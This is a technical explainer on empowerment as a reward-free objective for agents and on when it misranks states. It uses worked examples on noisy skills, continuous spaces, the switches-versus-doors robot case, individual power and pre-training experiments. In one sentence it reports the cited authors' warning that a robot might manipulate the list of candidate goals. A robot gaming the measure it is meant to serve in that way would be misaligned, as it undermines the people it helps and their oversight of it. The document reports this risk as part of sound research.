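A lower bound does not rank states. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From one, the agent has two skills that always reach their targets, and from the other, it has three skills that sometimes end at the wrong target.

| | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the chosen target | 1 | 23/30 |
| Chance of reaching each other target | 0 | 7/60 |
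| Mutual information | 0.69 nats | 0.39 nats |
| Guaranteed return | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Expected return of the best skill | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With two targets, the final state identifies the skill, so the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. With three targets, the uncertainty about the final state is ln 3 = 1.10 nats before the skill is known and 0.71 nats afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.39 nats.

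The returns are calculated from the mean of the largest of several normal variables, which is 1/√π = 0.564 standard deviations for two variables and 3/(2√π) = 0.846 for three. With two targets, each reward has a standard deviation of √2, so the best skill earns 0.564 × √2 = 0.80 on average. With three targets, the standard deviation is √3, and each skill's return is 0.65 times the reward at its own target plus 7/60 of the sum of all three rewards. That sum is the same for every skill and averages zero, so the best skill earns 0.65 × 0.846 × √3 = 0.95 on average.

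The state with less mutual information has the higher expected return. But the comparison sets each case's reward variance by its number of targets, so the variance is larger in the three-target case. If both starting states belong to one environment, every reward has the same standard deviation σ. The expected return is then 0.564σ from the two-target state and 0.550σ from the three-target state, so mutual information and expected return rank the states the same way.

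Empowerment can misrank states, although the published numbers show this only with unequal reward scales. A small change to the skills' success rates produces the misranking with equal scales too. If each of the three skills reaches its own target 80% of the time and each of the other two targets 10% of the time, the expected return is 0.592σ, although the mutual information is still only 0.46 nats.

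The disagreement arises because noise reduces information more than it reduces return. If the three skills in the table were perfectly reliable, they would have 1.10 nats of mutual information and an expected return of 1.47. Their errors remove 64% of the information but only 35% of the return.

When there is no noise and only the final state is rewarded, empowerment and the average largest reward rank states in the same order, because both increase with the number of states the agent can reach. In the two 5 × 5 rooms, an agent with five steps can reach 39 cells from the doorway and 30 from the centre of a room. The largest reward it can reach averages about 2.15σ from the doorway and 2.04σ from the centre, so the doorway is the better place to wait by only about 5%.

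### Unlimited empowerment in a tiny region

Theorem 4.3 assumes that neighbouring states have unrelated rewards. In a continuous space, rewards usually change gradually, and the guarantee then fails completely.

Ji and colleagues construct a state from which each of K skills jumps to its own target and stays there. The starting state's empowerment is γ log K, because the final state identifies the skill unless the run stops before the jump. A continuous space can fit any number of targets within a ball of radius ε, so empowerment has no upper limit even when the targets are this close together. But if the reward changes by at most one point per unit of distance, the expected returns of any two of these skills differ by at most 2γε.

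Suppose γ = 0.95 and an agent can jump to any of 1,024 points within a millimetre of a given spot. Its empowerment is 9.5 bits. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains the agent less than 0.002 points. From another state, the agent can jump to either of two points ten metres apart. Its empowerment there is only 0.95 bits, but the choice can be worth up to 9.5 points.

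Adding noise to the final observation, as Jung and colleagues did for the pendulum, can correct this. If the observed position has a random error with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the 1,024 points become nearly indistinguishable and their empowerment falls below 0.01 bits. The two distant points keep almost all of their empowerment. But the right amount of noise depends on the reward. A centimetre might suit a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas a surgical robot may need to distinguish points a millimetre apart.

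### Rewards that the skills cannot influence

Even in a finite environment, empowerment may not guarantee any return if the reward is not symmetric across states. Ji and colleagues show that the guaranteed return is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where it varies least. A direction is a pattern of rewards across the states, such as "more in the left room and less in the right". If the reward never varies along some direction, the guaranteed return is zero.

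The actual return can also be zero. Suppose an agent can enter any of eight rooms, which gives it 2.85 bits of empowerment with γ = 0.95. The reward may be good or bad, but it is always the same in all eight rooms. Every skill then has the same expected return, so the agent gains nothing by choosing between them. Adding more rooms would raise empowerment without limit and leave J at zero. This can happen even if the total variance of the reward is fixed, because all of that variance can lie in patterns that the skills do not affect.

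This agent loses nothing by waiting where it can choose from many rooms, unless it could have waited somewhere that gave it control over the things that affect reward.

### Seven switches against four goal rooms

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives such a case, in which a robot is supposed to help a person. The person stands in a hub next to four rooms and a board with seven switches. Each possible goal is to enter one particular room, so no goal involves the switches. The robot can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both. The person then has three steps.

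| What works | Distinct histories | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Doors | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

With working switches, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, because they can flip one of the seven switches or wait. With working doors, the person can stay in the hub for all three steps or enter one of the four rooms at any step and remain there. The switches give the person more empowerment, so a robot that maximises it would turn them on and leave the person unable to reach any goal.

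Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the older definition, which counts only final states, gives the same preference. Three steps can produce 64 switch settings (6 bits), compared with five final locations (2.32 bits).

Theorem 4.3 still applies to this environment if every combination of location and switch settings has its own independent reward. The best of 64 final states would then be worth about 2.3σ on average, compared with about 1.2σ for the best of five, so the switches would be the better choice. Empowerment and reward disagree in the construction because the goals depend on almost none of the differences between states that increase empowerment.

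### Measuring access to goals

The remedy is to count goals instead of outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure called individual power, which Heitzig and Potham had introduced in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026):

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all candidate goals g, and C(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. Discounting can reduce C for goals that take longer. With working doors, all four probabilities are 1, so individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With working switches, they are all zero and individual power is minus infinity.

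The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favors reliability. Suppose a person could either reach each of four rooms half the time or reach two rooms with certainty. With ζ = 1, both options score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the unreliable option drops to 0 bits and the reliable one stays at 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1.

One could also try to repair empowerment by measuring how much the person's goal influences what happens, a quantity Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. In one of their examples, a person has two possible goals and achieves the chosen one 90% of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. An agent that labels its own skills could correct for this by swapping the labels, but a person can't because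 their goals have fixed meanings.

Individual power requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, so it loses much of empowerment's appeal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot might manipulate the list, and they do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective on its own.

They also prove that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. An agent that can reliably achieve any one of N mutually exclusive goals must therefore have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. For example, a state with less than 2 bits cannot offer reliable access to four such goals. Low empowerment rules out a state as a place to wait for varied tasks, provided the observations cover everything the tasks depend on, but high empowerment does not show that a state is good.

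Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often the measures agree when environments aren't designed to be difficult. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a goal. Empowerment and individual power had an average rank correlation of 0.58, so they ranked a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, compared with 2% expected by chance. These environments favour agreement because every outcome matters to some goal, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from noise.

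### Pre-training an agent on empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence that empowerment helps with later tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, they trained agents to seek empowered states in a gridworld, then trained the same agents to reach particular goals.

Their reward for the first stage combines many horizons:

E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ E_k+1(s),

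where E_k+1 is the empowerment for k + 1 steps and k runs from 0 to 32. They set λ to 0.95, so that longer horizons count for less. This avoids having to choose one horizon, and performance depended little on λ. In the two 5 × 5 rooms, the sum is highest in the two cells next to the doorway. The doorway itself scores lower because the sum includes short horizons.

The agents had four moves and a waiting action, and episodes lasted 32 steps. Schneider and colleagues calculated empowerment exactly from the known dynamics and used several learning algorithms. The simplest, REINFORCE, makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The researchers also tested REINFORCE with a baseline that reduces the randomness of its updates, and an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future rewards.

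For each of these, the agent trained for 16 million steps on empowerment and then for another 16 million on a single goal cell. Schneider and colleagues repeated the second stage for every possible goal, for 835 runs per algorithm. With five random seeds, that implies 167 goal cells.

| Algorithm | Input | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | The agent's cell | Clearly faster learning |
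| Actor-critic | The agent's cell | Faster learning, with a smaller advantage |
| DQN | Image showing agent and goal | Faster learning and better final results |
| PPO | Image showing agent and goal | No clear difference |

DQN and PPO are more elaborate algorithms, and their agents had a new random goal in each episode. Schneider and colleagues report these results as learning curves without final scores, and describe the differences for DQN and PPO as comparatively small. They suggest that pre-training makes learning steadier, which helps less when the algorithm already does this.

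Pre-training helped REINFORCE less when the empowerment horizon was short or very long. At 32 steps, the empowerment map was nearly flat. The combined reward worked best. In a version of the grid where 20% of moves went sideways, REINFORCE agents pre-trained on five-step empowerment also learned faster than agents without pre-training.

Schneider and colleagues also tried pre-training the agent to imitate the action distribution that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds for each state. This teaches the agent to use its control without looking for better states. It helped, but less than seeking empowered states did.

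The comparison counts only the steps of the second stage, so the pre-trained agents had twice as much training in total. Leaving out the first stage is reasonable if one pre-trained agent is reused for many tasks, since 16 million steps spread over 167 goals come to about 96,000 per goal. But no comparison agent was pre-trained on another reward-free objective, such as curiosity or reaching random cells, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit is specific to empowerment. It also tests empowerment as a starting point for learning, whereas Theorem 4.3 concerns an agent that already has its skills and only has to choose one.

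### What the hypothesis has to assume

Schneider and colleagues tested every cell as a goal, which comes close to the even spread of rewards in Theorem 4.3. Each failure violates one of the conditions in the next table.

| Condition | Case that meets it | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome is known in advance to be better than the others | Every cell is equally likely to be the goal | A pendulum that has to stay at an oblique angle |
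| Rewards depend on the differences that empowerment counts | Goals are cells, and the agent observes its cell | Switches that no goal involves |
| Outcomes that count as different can have very different rewards | Separate cells of a grid | Points within a millimetre of each other |
| Actions have reliable effects | A grid without slipping | Three skills that often reach the wrong target |

Unreliable actions are the least serious problem, because the guarantee still holds under noise and only the ranking gets worse. A designer can also use the dynamics alone to check how reliable actions are. The other three conditions concern the reward, so nobody can check them without knowing something about future tasks.

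Designers supply this knowledge when they set up the calculation. Ji and colleagues did so in Crafter by restricting empowerment to the inventory. In the switch example, leaving the switches out of the observation would reduce their empowerment from 9 bits to zero and make the doors the better choice. Designers also decide which differences are too small to matter when they choose a noise level. The calculation itself uses no reward, but its usefulness depends on how well these choices fit the eventual task.

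Ji and colleagues conclude that the AI Empowerment Hypothesis is not generally true for current definitions of empowerment. As worded, the hypothesis is only that empowerment leads to behaviour useful for "a range" of goals, which is almost always true for some range. A proof and some experiments now support it for goals spread evenly over the outcomes that the agent observes. But when goals depend on only a few of those outcomes, the most empowered state can be the worst place to wait.
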